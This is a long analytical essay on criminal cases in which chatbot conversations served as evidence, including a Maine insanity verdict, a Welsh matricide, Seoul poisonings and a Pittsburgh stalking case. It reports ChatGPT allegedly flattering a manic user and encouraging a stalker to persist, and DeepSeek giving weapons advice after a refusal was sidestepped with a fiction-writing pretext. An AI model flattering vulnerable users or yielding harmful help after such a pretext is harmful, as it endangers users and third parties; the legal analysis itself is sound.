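Dr Melissa Jankowski, a forensic psychologist with the State Forensic Service, diagnosed Whittemore with bipolar I disorder with psychotic features. Bipolar I disorder is a severe, lifelong illness that can cause extreme swings between depression and mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. She said Whittemore was in a manic episode at the time of the attack and had become psychotic, meaning that he held delusional beliefs and was misperceiving reality.

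Jankowski said Whittemore had told her that he used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day before the attack and talked to it as if it were a companion. By his account, it had praised him as smart and special and assured him that he was doing OK. In Jankowski's opinion, his preoccupation with AI and the stress of his job appeared to have contributed to his becoming mentally unstable.

Dr April O'Grady, a psychiatrist for the defence, described Whittemore's delusions. He had told her he thought machines were populating the world and robots were taking over the earth. He believed his wife had become part machine.

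Retellings of the testimony have made the chatbot's role sound more certain. The Bangor Daily News, working from another newspaper's court report, wrote that his use of AI and work stress "combined to push" him to instability, omitting Jankowski's qualifier "appear". It also dated the attack a day early and wrongly called O'Grady a psychologist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, states more carefully that the reporting links ChatGPT to his decline but does not establish any direct instruction to commit violence. The entry lists two press reports, but one drew on the other, so public knowledge of the testimony comes essentially from one reporter in the courtroom.

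### What the finding rested on

The verdict did not depend on the evidence about ChatGPT. The diagnosis of manic psychosis met the requirement for a severe abnormality in Maine's insanity test, and the experts testified that the defendant lacked the mental capacity to realise he was doing wrong. Using a chatbot for 14 hours a day would not have excused him if he had known that he was doing wrong.

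The statute does not require the illness to have a particular cause, and the Maine Legislature's exclusion for heavy drinking and drug use would hardly cover chatbot use. A defendant whose psychosis arose entirely from conversations with a chatbot could presumably use the defence, so long as the psychosis was severe enough. Murphy did not have to decide that point, because Jankowski had diagnosed a recognised illness and described the chatbot as only one of two contributing stresses.

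O'Grady's evidence suggests why Whittemore might not have seen killing his wife as wrong. It explains the attack on his mother less well, since no report mentions a similar belief about her. Jankowski's broader opinion, that Whittemore was misperceiving reality, applies to both attacks.

A prosecutor could have cited some evidence to contest the plea, though remorse minutes after an attack is weak evidence of what a person understood during it. Whittemore told police he was sorry and had killed the people he loved most. He used the word "murdered", and he fled when his father confronted him. Jennifer Ackerman, the assistant attorney general prosecuting the case, told the court that Whittemore's remarks came between screams and nonsensical statements.

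No report of the hearing mentions an expert who disagreed with Jankowski and O'Grady. Jankowski worked for a state service and O'Grady for the defence, so the agreement did not come from one side alone. Maine prosecutors sometimes contest such pleas. In the earlier murder trial of a man named Sweeney, the state argued that he had known exactly what he was doing and had acted out of jealousy. Riley, the psychologist who later found Whittemore incompetent, testified for the state that the medical reports he had read mentioned no hallucinations or delusional jealousy.

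### The family's objections

Margaux's relatives and friends, some of whom had travelled from France, asked Murphy to send Whittemore to prison. Several said he was dangerous and should never return to society. Margaux's mother, speaking through a translator, said she wished with all her heart for him to be punished. The hearing fell the day after her daughter's birthday. Margaux's injuries were so severe that the family could not hold a proper viewing at her funeral.

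Murphy expressed sympathy but said that the evidence and the law were clear. The family wanted, among other things, protection from Whittemore, which committal can provide for as long as doctors and a judge consider him dangerous. But Maine law does not allow a person who was not criminally responsible to be punished, however terrible the act.

Some of the relatives also said that Whittemore's own family should have recognised his illness and taken him to get help. Margaux and Dorothy had both noticed his sleeplessness. If his account of the conversations is accurate, ChatGPT was telling him that he was doing OK, which could have made him less willing to accept help, though nobody has reported that he refused any.

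### No sign of the chat log

Some of the evidence of Whittemore's psychosis came from people who saw or heard him on the day of the killing, but the court heard about his ChatGPT use only from Whittemore himself, through Jankowski. No report shows that she, O'Grady, the police or the lawyers examined his chat log, or that an opposing expert tested his account, though either may have happened without being reported.

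The figure of 14 hours is therefore hard to interpret, because it is a maximum and no report gives Whittemore's average use or how long the heavy use lasted. A person recalling a manic episode after months of treatment could also easily misjudge the hours. The court in Chail's case had exact messages with dates, but for Whittemore there are three short paraphrases of praise or reassurance, without the messages that prompted them. Telling him he was "doing OK" would have been reckless if he had just written that his wife was turning into a machine, but ordinary if he had written that he was tired and worried about work.

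No report describes him discussing the robots with ChatGPT, and their presence in his delusions is weak evidence that ChatGPT introduced them. The chat log could show whether ChatGPT introduced the idea, agreed with it or argued against it, or whether the idea never came up.

### A cause of mania, or a sign of it?

Even if the figure of 14 hours a day were verified, it would not show that ChatGPT had made Whittemore ill, because mania itself could cause that much use. Manic people tend to sleep less, talk more and throw themselves into projects, and a chatbot can keep responding after friends and relatives have gone to bed.

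Studies that track patients through their phones and wearable devices partly support this reading. Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, reviewed 57 such studies and found that mania and its milder form, hypomania, were associated with more physical activity, shorter sleep and more communication. Another review, *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, reports that patients' screens stayed on longer in manic and mixed states than when their mood was stable. Most of the studies that Kutcher and colleagues reviewed had 50 participants or fewer, and they measured phone use through things like calls, texts, typing and screen time. Heavy chatbot use would be a natural consequence of the general increase in communication during mania, but the studies did not measure it.

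Conversely, chatbots could plausibly bring on or prolong mania. In *Chatbots and delusions*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2025) suggested that they could do so by boosting elated mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with racing thoughts, feeding hypersexuality and reducing the user's sleep. He tried this out by opening a new ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least hypomanic. By its third reply, the chatbot was praising him warmly. It later helped him write a flirtatious text to a waitress who was serving his family, and produced a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets.

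Østergaard acknowledged that this was a single conversation, held to prove a point, and that he might have led the chatbot on. He also wrote that firm evidence of chatbots driving mania was lacking. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a later study by his group, which searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found cases of worsened delusions and possibly worsened mania. These patients were already ill, so it is hard to tell from their records whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

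ChatGPT reportedly told Whittemore that he was special, and he was sleeping badly before the attack. Both details fit Østergaard's proposal, but they fit the opposite explanation equally well. A man whose mood is already rising may ask for praise and remember it, and sleeplessness is a standard symptom of mania. There is no report that he spent those four nights on ChatGPT.

The two explanations are compatible. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads a person to use a chatbot intensively and that the use then makes the illness worse. Jankowski's cautious wording is consistent with this. Work stress, the other factor she cited, could also have driven Whittemore both to ChatGPT and towards mania. The most likely explanation is probably a loop in which some of the 14 hours was a symptom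 and some of the replies made the symptom worse, but the public evidence cannot establish that the replies had this effect.

The order of events would help separate these possibilities. If Whittemore's use had climbed for weeks while he was sleeping normally and seemed well to his wife, ChatGPT would look more like a cause, whereas heavy use that began after the sleeplessness and grand ideas would look more like a result. Early mania can be hard to spot, so even a dated log might not settle the question without accounts from people who lived with him. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask whether a patient's use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress, and consider reading parts of the chats with the patient.

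Whether ChatGPT helped set off the episode could still matter to Whittemore's doctors and to the judge who decides on his release. If it did, his access to chatbots affects the risk of another episode. If his heavy use was only a symptom, a sudden return to it would be a warning sign that he was becoming ill again.

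## The Prestatyn murder and other cases in which chats served as proof of planning

Tristan Roberts, 18, used a chatbot to prepare the murder of his mother, with whom he lived in Prestatyn, North Wales. He used DeepSeek, a general assistant from the Chinese company of the same name, much as he might have used a search engine. Nothing reported from the exchange suggests friendship, romance or delusion. The judge in Whittemore's case heard detailed evidence of psychosis and, as far as anyone has reported, saw no chat log. In Roberts's case there was plenty of written evidence of a plan, and the psychiatric evidence gave him no defence.

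Roberts pleaded guilty to murder at Mold Crown Court on 5 February 2026. On 25 March Judge Rowlands sentenced him to custody for life, with a minimum term of 22 years and six months, and gave his reasons in *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks* (2026). The six-page remarks do not mention DeepSeek.

### The weeks before the killing

Angela Shellis, a 45-year-old teacher, was walking with a crutch after a knee injury. Her son had become aggressive at home, and she had tried to get help for him. On 17 October 2025 she told a social worker and friends that he had bought a knife and a hammer (Elliott, 2026, *Misogynistic teen jailed for life after murdering mother in hammer attack*). The next day she wrote a note asking whether she would be safe in her room that night.

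Roberts left evidence of his plan in several places. He bought weapons and protective clothing, and spent hours researching online how to kill and how to hide the evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026) refers to evidence of this research on his laptop. On the group-chat platform Discord, he wrote that he was going to kill his mother for "revenge, justice and vengeance". He was repeatedly blocked there but set up new accounts and saved his messages as screenshots, according to Newswav's *Teenager jailed for life after killing his mother with a hammer*. He also kept digital notes, and in one he gave "hatred of women" as a motive.

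He attacked his mother at home late on 23 October. Some hours later he persuaded her to go out with him by promising to take her for medical help, then killed her at a nearby nature reserve. He recorded much of this on a dictaphone and boasted about it on Discord afterwards.

### A refusal and a pretext

DeepSeek refused when Roberts asked for advice suited to an inexperienced killer, but answered after he said he was researching a book, LADbible reported. The court heard that the answer included advice about weapons. LADbible's headline, that the chatbot told him to kill his mother, overstates the reported exchange. Roberts asked about the means of killing, and no one has reported that DeepSeek suggested a victim or encouraged him to kill anyone.

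No report gives the date of the exchange, so it is hard to say what difference the answer made. Roberts bought several weapons, at least one by 17 October, and, according to Elliott, had planned the murder for three weeks. The advice could have affected how he carried out the plan, but it is much less likely to have affected his decision to go through with it.

The pretext counts against Roberts in a way that the advice does not, because a person who pretends to be writing a novel to get past a refusal has understood that his real purpose is unacceptable. In an English insanity case, this would be strong evidence that he knew his act was wrong, the issue that divided the psychiatrists in Keal. It also suggests determination, since he worked around the refusal as he did the blocks on Discord. Chail's published log contains no comparable evidence, because his companion chatbot never objected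 to the killing.

The pretext only partly excuses DeepSeek's maker. The chatbot refused the open request, and it could not see the weapons in his bedroom. But claiming to be writing a book is a well-known way to get round a chatbot's restrictions, and he made the claim after the chatbot had already refused him. A human librarian who heard the two requests in that order would probably not have believed the second. The case at Mold did not raise the question of whether such an answer could make a company criminally responsible, but Florida's attorney general has opened an investigation of that kind over the Florida State University shooting.

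### What the psychiatric evidence ruled out

As a child, Roberts was diagnosed with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and was seen by youth mental health services. He also had a history of self-harm. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, psychiatric reports found him fit to plead.

In a report dated 2 February, three days before Roberts pleaded guilty, Dr Tom Wynne found no abnormality of mental functioning at the time of the killing. Diminished responsibility requires such an abnormality, so the report left Roberts with no realistic way to reduce the charge to manslaughter. Wynne thought Roberts might have been showing signs of an emerging personality disorder but did not diagnose one. In his opinion, no significant mental disorder had substantially affected Roberts's behaviour, and Roberts would have known what he was doing and been able to control himself.

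The defence barrister, David Elias KC, accepted that Roberts's deteriorating mental health was no defence but argued that it must have contributed to the murder. Rowlands said it did mitigate what Roberts had done but could not reduce his culpability "to any great degree". Roberts's diagnoses of autism and ADHD were genuine, but nobody had shown the connection with the murder that English sentencing guidance requires.

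### How the judge built the minimum term

The murder carried a mandatory life sentence, so the judge only had to decide how long Roberts must serve before the Parole Board can consider releasing him. The starting point was 25 years because Roberts was 18 and had taken a weapon to the scene. He had turned 18 eleven days before his mother's death. At 17, his starting point would have been 23 years.

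Rowlands then listed what made the offence worse, beginning with "a very significant degree of premeditation" over some weeks. The other factors were the attack on Shellis in her own home, her limited mobility, the length of her ordeal and Roberts's earlier youth court finding for carrying a knife. He weighed these against Roberts's age and mental health, found that the aggravating factors far outweighed the mitigation, and raised the figure to 27 years. He then took off four and a half years for the guilty plea, which was the maximum reduction for murder of one sixth. He did not hold it against Roberts that he had waited for the psychiatric report before pleading. After credit for 148 days spent in custody, 22 years and 34 days remained.

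The judge gave only the net increase of two years, so it is unclear how much he added for planning or took off for mental health. In Chail's case, Hilliard had stated how much he took off each count for mental disorder.

DeepSeek had no separate effect on the sentence. The judge cited the hours of internet research as part of the planning. He may have been including the DeepSeek exchange, which would then have counted slightly against Roberts. He did not treat it as mitigation, and there is no report that the defence asked him to. Chail's lawyers could connect the chatbot to an illness that distorted his judgement, but Roberts had no such illness and had to deceive DeepSeek to get an answer.

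The Discord posts mattered much more than the DeepSeek exchange, and the judge described them directly. Roberts named the victim in them, gave a motive and stated his intention, and in later ones he boasted about the killing. A question to a chatbot about weapons reveals none of this unless the user explains himself, and Roberts had lied about his reasons. The DeepSeek exchange would have been weak evidence on its own, and prosecutors hardly needed it because they had the posts, the purchases and the recording.

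### The Seoul motel deaths: a reply as proof of knowledge

A chat log mattered much more in the trial of Kim So-young, 20, in Seoul, because the dispute was about what she knew. Prosecutors charged her with murdering two men and injuring four others by giving them drinks laced with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. She admitted giving men the drugs but said she had only wanted to put them to sleep.

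Korean law recognises conditional intent, which Financial News' *Kim So-young faces first-instance sentencing today in Gangbuk Motel killings case* (2026) describes as foreseeing that one's act may kill and accepting that outcome. The prosecution therefore did not have to show that Kim wanted anyone to die. Her lawyers argued that, as a young woman without medical training, she had not foreseen that her actions might kill.

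Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026) reports the judgment's account of her ChatGPT conversations. In December 2025, after one man had lost consciousness and gone to hospital, she asked whether sleeping pills and antidepressants would show up in a drug test. When he woke and said he would go to the police, she told ChatGPT she was worried that officers might misunderstand and think she had drugged him. In January, before meeting another man, she asked whether too many sleeping pills could kill a person, and ChatGPT answered that they could in the worst case. She also asked about the sentences for involuntary manslaughter and for abandoning someone who then dies. The same day, she left the man unconscious in a motel, and he died.

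The court treated the conversations as key evidence of how Kim had learned of the danger. *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the court accepted she might not have known of it at first, but found that she later learned of it from ChatGPT and other platforms. ChatGPT's reply was most important as evidence for the January death. For the second man's death, in February, prosecutors could also point out that she had used the same method while under investigation, although Kim said she heard of both deaths only when police arrested her.

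Kim also said that past sexual violence had left her with post-traumatic stress disorder and that she had drugged the men to protect herself. The court rejected this. Financial News' *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case* (2026) reports that a medical opinion found no symptoms of the disorder, and that the judges saw no sign that the men had tried to assault her. The judges thought her main motive was money, but they took account of her father's abuse, childhood bullying and low intelligence.

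On 27 August 2026 the court convicted her of both murders, acquitted her of injuring one of the four other men, and sentenced her to life imprisonment. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty, but the judges decided against it partly because they found that her intent had been conditional rather than direct. The log fit that finding because it could show that she knew the drugs might kill, but not that she wanted them to. In England, knowing that a victim might die would not be enough for murder, which requires an intention to kill or cause serious harm.

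Both sides appealed. Kim denied the charges again at the first appeal hearing, and the judges planned to finish hearing arguments in December, according to Edaily's *'강북모텔 연쇄살인' 김소영 2심 첫 재판…12월 변론 종결* (2026).

### The University of South Florida killings

Prosecutors in Tampa accuse Hisham Abugharbieh, 26, of fatally stabbing his roommate, Zamil Limon, and Limon's friend Nahida Bristy, both doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Friends reported the two missing on 17 April 2026. Court TV's *Suspect in USF students’ deaths asked Chat GPT for advice* (2026) reproduces a dated list of purchases and ChatGPT questions from the prosecutors' motion to hold him without bond.

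In the most damaging entry, from 13 April, Abugharbieh allegedly asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a human in a rubbish bag and threw it in a dumpster. When ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked how "they" would find out. The second question is worse for him than the first because it is about detection rather than the danger. Police later found Limon's body in a rubbish bag. By then, prosecutors say, Abugharbieh had ordered duct tape, rubbish bags and lighter fuel.

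Other entries are much weaker evidence of planning. On 15 April he allegedly asked about keeping a gun at home without a licence, and on 19 April whether his neighbours would hear his gun, but prosecutors say the victims were stabbed to death. On 23 April he asked what "missing endangered adult" meant, which an innocent person whose roommate had vanished might well ask. The questions of 19 and 23 April came after the disappearance, so they cannot show that he planned it.

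A grand jury indicted Abugharbieh on 7 May, and WUSF's *Roommate indicted in USF doctoral students' slayings* (2026) reported seven counts. By his arraignment on 18 May, he faced eight charges in a single trial, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Nobody had reported a verdict or any psychiatric evidence by early December.

The State Attorney is seeking the death penalty, partly on the ground that the killings were "cold, calculated, and premeditated", according to *State Attorney’s Office Seeking Death Penalty* (Office of the State Attorney, 13th Judicial Circuit, 2026). Prosecutors could therefore use the April questions both to prove premeditated murder and to argue for a death sentence. They also have evidence of blood in the apartment, phone location data and Abugharbieh's changing account of a car journey, so their case does not depend on ChatGPT.

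### Two teenagers, in Massachusetts and Finland

A Massachusetts teenager is charged with murdering his mother and younger brother. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Arjun Aravind?* (2026) reports an allegation that he had used ChatGPT for fantasies about killing his family. He allegedly asked it for both stories and ideas, so a court may have to decide whether he was writing fiction, rehearsing a plan or both. As of August 2026, the investigation was continuing and no psychiatric evidence was public.

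In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived, and police investigated the attack as attempted murder. Press reports at the time described a manifesto and said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations. That would fit a charge that depends on planning, but the reports do not establish what he asked or what ChatGPT answered. A manifesto also states its author's purpose openly, so a chat log may add little evidence of intent, just as it added little to the Discord posts in Roberts's case.

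### Why a question helps the prosecution

A chat log usually shows the answer as well as the question, and a follow-up suggests that the user read it. A search history shows what someone typed and perhaps which pages they opened, but they can say they never read them. Kim's lawyers could argue that she lacked medical knowledge, but the judges had ChatGPT's reply to her that the pills could kill.

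People also tend to describe their situation to a chatbot, give reasons and ask about consequences. A question about punishment is especially harmful to a defendant because it shows that he connected his conduct with a crime. Edaily's *"살려주세요"…'강북 모텔 살인' 김소영, 사형 구형에 마지막 호소* (2026) reports that the Seoul prosecutors relied on Kim's questions about penalties and overdose to argue that she intended to kill. In England, a question about punishment would also make an insanity defence harder, because it would suggest that the defendant knew the act was a crime.

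The same messages help the defendant less than the prosecution. A practical question is orderly and directed at a goal, so it does not look like a symptom. To present it as one, he needs a psychiatrist who can connect it with a disorder, and Roberts's psychiatric report suggested the opposite. If he says the question was innocent, he may have to testify and face cross-examination about every other message in the log. American hearsay rules add to the imbalance because they let prosecutors use a defendant's own past statements against him, but often stop him from offering his earlier denials as proof that they were true. Kim's messages worrying that police would misunderstand did not help her in Seoul either.

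### Where the inference is weak

Many people ask chatbots alarming questions and harm nobody. If, to use invented numbers, 100,000 people a year asked whether sleeping pills can kill and ten of them went on to poison someone, treating the question as a sign of a future poisoner would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. The question is therefore a very poor way to find a killer among all users. At trial, it can still be good evidence against a person whom other facts already connect with a death, as when the woman who gave the dead man his drink had asked it that same day.

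A chat's value as proof of planning therefore depends on those other facts. Kim had told ChatGPT that doctors had once prescribed her sleeping pills, and someone in that position could ask about overdose because she feared for her own safety or was suicidal. Her question about manslaughter sentences makes those explanations much less likely. If she had asked only about overdose, weeks before meeting the man, the prosecution would have found it harder to prove planning.

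Claims to be writing fiction are harder to assess, because the pretext Roberts used is true for many people. A crime novelist may ask a chatbot how an inexperienced killer would choose a weapon, be refused, and then explain that she is writing a book, and her log would look like his. Investigators can check whether a manuscript exists and whether the questions follow its plot or the user's own life. Even a story about killing one's own family can express anger with no intention of acting on it. It becomes more serious if the details are real, such as the layout of the house or the hours when a brother is home, and more serious still if the writer starts buying what the character would need.

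Intrusive thoughts are probably the easiest to misread. These unwanted, distressing ideas are often about harming a loved one and are common in obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who have them may seek reassurance repeatedly, and a chatbot will answer at any hour. A mother terrified that she might hurt her baby could ask how likely it is, what it would take and whether she would go to prison. Out of context, each question looks like planning. A psychiatrist would want to read the whole log to see whether the thought frightened or attracted her, and whether she was trying to prevent harm, for example by hiding the knives, or preparing for it, for example by buying one.

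## The Pittsburgh stalking prosecution: a chatbot that cheered the defendant on

Federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh used ChatGPT's replies differently in their December 2025 indictment of Brett Dadig on charges of stalking and threatening 11 women. In the exchanges that reporters have quoted from the indictment, ChatGPT praises Dadig, treats his critics as a sign of success and suggests where he might find a wife. Those exchanges contain no questions about weapons, drugs or the police. Dadig, 31, pleaded guilty in March 2026, and by late October a judge had sentenced him to nearly four years in prison.

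### The women and the gyms

Dadig lived in Whitehall, a borough near Pittsburgh. He considered himself a social media influencer and ran a Spotify podcast, much of it about his wish to marry. FBI agent Nestoryak's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (2025) set out the first three charges and described the women without naming them.

One of them met Dadig at an event in June 2025. He told her he had met his future wife, took her parents' numbers from her phone and texted them that he was excited to be their future son-in-law. The following Monday he turned up at the Pilates studio where she worked. She broke off contact within weeks. He then sent her a nude photograph of himself, rang the studio repeatedly from different numbers and posted her name and workplace on Instagram.

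On 16 August she obtained an emergency protection-from-abuse order, a Pennsylvania court order meant to keep an abuser away. Dadig responded with a podcast episode full of threats, and police arrested him for violating the order. On 22 August he went to the studio again. The staff locked him out, and police arrested him a second time.

He treated the others in much the same way. He promised police that he would stay away from a yoga studio, then went back and threatened to sue its owner. He read his listeners abusive messages to a woman he had briefly dated, told them which neighbourhood she lived in, and talked of breaking fingers. As Pittsburgh gyms banned him, he moved on to New York, Florida, Iowa and Ohio. The most serious allegation comes from Iowa, where the indictment says he followed a woman to her car, put his hands around her neck and touched her "private areas".

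Nestoryak's affidavit never mentions ChatGPT. It had to show probable cause for three counts of cyberstalking, and the calls, posts and visits were enough. ChatGPT first appeared in the 14-count indictment that prosecutors announced on 2 December.

### ChatGPT's replies, as Dadig told them

Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes the indictment at the greatest length. On his podcast, Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and his "best friend". He asked it what his future wife would be like and "where the hell is she at?" It allegedly told him that he might meet her at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women and go to places where the "wife type" gathers. It also allegedly said that his job was to "keep broadcasting every story, every post", and that she would recognise him more easily if he carried himself like a husband.

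According to the indictment, ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant money. It said people were "literally organizing around your name, good or bad", and called this the definition of relevance. It allegedly told him that God's plan was for him to build a "platform", and that the haters were "building a voice in you that can't be ignored".

These quotations appear to come from what Dadig said on air, and nobody has published the chat log. He was performing for an audience and had a reason to make ChatGPT sound impressed by him. But he spoke before he faced federal charges, so he was probably not preparing a defence.

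The meaning of ChatGPT's replies depends heavily on what Dadig had typed before each one, and almost none of that is public. "Keep broadcasting" is bland marketing advice if he had said only that some listeners disliked his show. But from 8 September 2025 a court order barred him from mentioning one of the women on his podcast, and if he had told ChatGPT about that order, the same words would have encouraged him to break it. No report says whether he told ChatGPT about the orders, the bans or the arrests, and none of the quoted replies refers to a particular victim or approves a threat.

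A TribLive editorial pointed out that prosecutors had brought up Dadig's comments about AI and that he had not yet offered any defence. The headline of Ward's report for the same outlet, *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, makes the comments sound like his excuse. The indictment's key sentence, which Ward quotes, is more careful: "Dadig viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior." This is a claim about how Dadig understood the replies, and it could be true even if an ordinary reader would have found them harmless.

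### Why prosecutors included the encouragement

To be guilty of cyberstalking under the federal statute, a defendant must intend to injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. The defendant must also use the internet, a phone or something similar for a course of conduct, meaning repeated acts. That conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause (or be likely to cause) substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone encouraged the defendant.

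The replies help somewhat to explain why Dadig kept returning to places that had banned him. His talk of haters would also make it hard to believe any claim that he never understood how unwelcome he was, because it shows that he knew people were angry with him and had decided that their anger was good for business. But the prosecutors already had two protection orders and several arrests to prove that he knew he was unwelcome.

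The replies are weaker as evidence of intent, and some of them help the defence. Wanting attention or money is different from wanting to frighten someone. A man who asks where his future wife is seems to want a romance, and his lawyer could say that he was courting women clumsily rather than trying to intimidate them. That argument might have been plausible for the first meeting in June, but by August he was threatening women who had rejected him. The threats are much stronger evidence of intent than anything ChatGPT allegedly said.

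Prosecutors probably included the chatbot's encouragement mainly to make their account more persuasive. American indictments often include background that the prosecution does not strictly need, and this one came out while Dadig was in custody awaiting a detention hearing on 15 December. A defendant who takes every objection as proof that he is on the right path looks like a poor candidate for release on conditions. Prosecutors have not given this as their reason, though, and they may have wanted only to explain an odd pattern of behaviour.

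In the U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), First Assistant United States Attorney Troy Rivetti accused Dadig of "weaponizing modern technology". The statement says that Dadig tried to meet women at gyms "relying on advice" from a chatbot. This implies that the advice came first, but no public account says when he received it. ChatGPT may have suggested gyms because Dadig had told it that he already spent his time there.

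### A guilty plea and a sentence within the guidelines

Dadig stayed in custody and pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, which lowered the maximum sentence from 70 years to 55. Each charge that involved violating a protection order carried at least 12 months. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) repeats that he relied on a chatbot's advice, but attributes this to the indictment. A guilty plea admits the elements of the offence, and encouragement from a chatbot is not one of them, so the plea did not settle what ChatGPT had told him.

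According to TribLive, his lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been severely ill at the time of the offences. Dadig had been depressed for much of 2024 and became manic in 2025, when he spent too much, travelled compulsively and had grandiose thoughts. Hospitals in Florida admitted him three times that autumn. He was taking psychiatric medication by the time of the plea. Capozzi said he was not trying to minimise what Dadig had done or the women's fear.

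No report mentions a dispute over Dadig's competence or a forensic psychiatrist who assessed him. An insanity defence would have been difficult. Federal law requires the defendant to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a severe mental disease left him unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. Dadig had promised police that he would stay away, used aliases after the bans and said on his podcast that he was willing to go back to jail, which suggests that he knew he was breaking the rules.

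The advisory federal sentencing guidelines recommended 41 to 51 months. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported on 21 October that the defendant had received nearly four years, which is within that range, and that the judge had called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable". Subject to the mandatory minimums, she could have gone below 41 months if she had thought that illness or the chatbot's encouragement greatly reduced his blame. The press coverage does not set out her reasoning, so she may still have given either some weight when choosing a sentence within the range.

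Other recent federal stalking sentences have been both shorter and longer than Dadig's. A New Hampshire man who stalked three former partners over five years received 41 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Dover Man Sentenced to 41 Months in Federal Prison for Stalking* (2025). An Ohio man received 78 months for graphic threats against three women, according to Richland Source's *Shelby man sentenced to 6 years in federal prison for cyberstalking* (2026). The comparison is rough because sentences also depend on criminal records and the details of the threats, but nothing in it suggests that Dadig's sentence was greatly reduced.

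### Grandiosity and grievance without delusion

Encouragement can affect people who are not psychotic. Grandiosity is an inflated sense of one's own importance or abilities, and a grievance is a settled feeling of having been wronged by others. Either can become delusional, but many people have both and remain in touch with reality. A podcaster who thinks he will be famous is grandiose, but he would be deluded if he believed that he already controlled the country's radio stations with his thoughts.

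It is unclear whether Dadig was psychotic. He wrote online that doctors had diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder and with bipolar disorder, "current episode manic severe with psychotic features". (The victims had seen these claims, and Nestoryak cited them as one reason for the women's fear.) Capozzi, however, spoke of grandiose thinking, which mania often produces without delusions, and there is no report that the court found Dadig psychotic.

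His own statements do not settle whether he was delusional. He called himself "God's assassin", which could be a religious delusion or a boast. In November 2025 he claimed that someone was spying on him for the yoga studio, which could be a persecutory delusion or an ordinary suspicion, since the studio really had reported him to the police. Calling a woman he had just met his future wife sounds like erotomania, the delusion that another person is in love with the patient, but he also complained that no woman wanted him, which is nearly the opposite belief. After threatening on his podcast that people who came after him would not live to tell the tale, he added that he meant this "figuratively", so he evidently understood how the threat would sound.

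The beliefs that ChatGPT is said to have encouraged were mostly not delusions. Controversy does attract an audience, and an audience can bring in money. People were also organising against the defendant, since gyms were banning him and women were going to court. The replies distorted the meaning of these facts by presenting opposition as a measure of his success, when it was a reason to stop. The remark about God's plan comes closest to a delusion, but many religious people would say something similar about their careers.

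A chatbot's encouragement may make a man with a grievance more confident and more persistent, but it gives him no insanity defence. He still knows that the woman has told him to leave her alone and that a judge has ordered him to, whereas someone acting on a delusion may not understand that he is doing wrong.

Encouraging grievances may do as much harm overall as encouraging delusions, because far more people have grievances. A chatbot that disagrees is also more likely to persuade someone with a grievance than someone with a delusion. An angry man might be persuaded that his podcast is frightening people and could land him in jail. Dadig ignored that message from police and judges, so it is far from certain that he would have accepted it from ChatGPT.

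### The friend who eggs an offender on

Dadig would be just as guilty if a human friend had given him the same advice, because an adult who commits a crime with a friend's approval has still chosen to commit it. Courts may reduce a sentence when someone threatened, exploited or manipulated the offender, particularly if the offender was young or ill. They rarely have much sympathy for a defendant who merely had someone's approval, and they have less if he sought it.

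The friend could be guilty too. Federal law punishes a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence as if he had committed it himself, but courts require that he meant to help the crime succeed. A friend who knew nothing of the harassment and said that gyms were a good place to meet women would be innocent, but one who knew about the protection order and urged Dadig to go to the Pilates studio anyway could face prosecution.

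In practice, prosecutors have an easier case when the friend joins in the stalking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* in a 2021 San Francisco case accuses a woman of cyberstalking and of conspiring with a younger person to commit it. The main targets were people with whom the younger person had, or wanted, a romantic relationship. The woman allegedly took part in a campaign of hundreds of abusive messages, so prosecutors did not have to rely on encouragement alone.

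ChatGPT is not a legal person, so it cannot be an accomplice or a conspirator, and the indictment named Dadig as the only defendant. The federal sentencing guidelines allow a lower sentence for someone who played a minor part in a crime with several participants, but a participant has to be a person who is criminally responsible. Dadig therefore could not seek this reduction by arguing that ChatGPT was the ringleader.

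His lawyer could still have used the replies as mitigation by linking them to his illness. The argument would be that a manic man already inclined to grandiose ideas asked a program for guidance and received replies that God had a plan for him and that his critics were making him stronger, and that mania made him more likely than a healthy person to believe them. The link to illness is probably essential, since Chail's judge made no separate reduction for the chatbot's influence. Reports of Dadig's plea hearing do not mention Capozzi making this argument.

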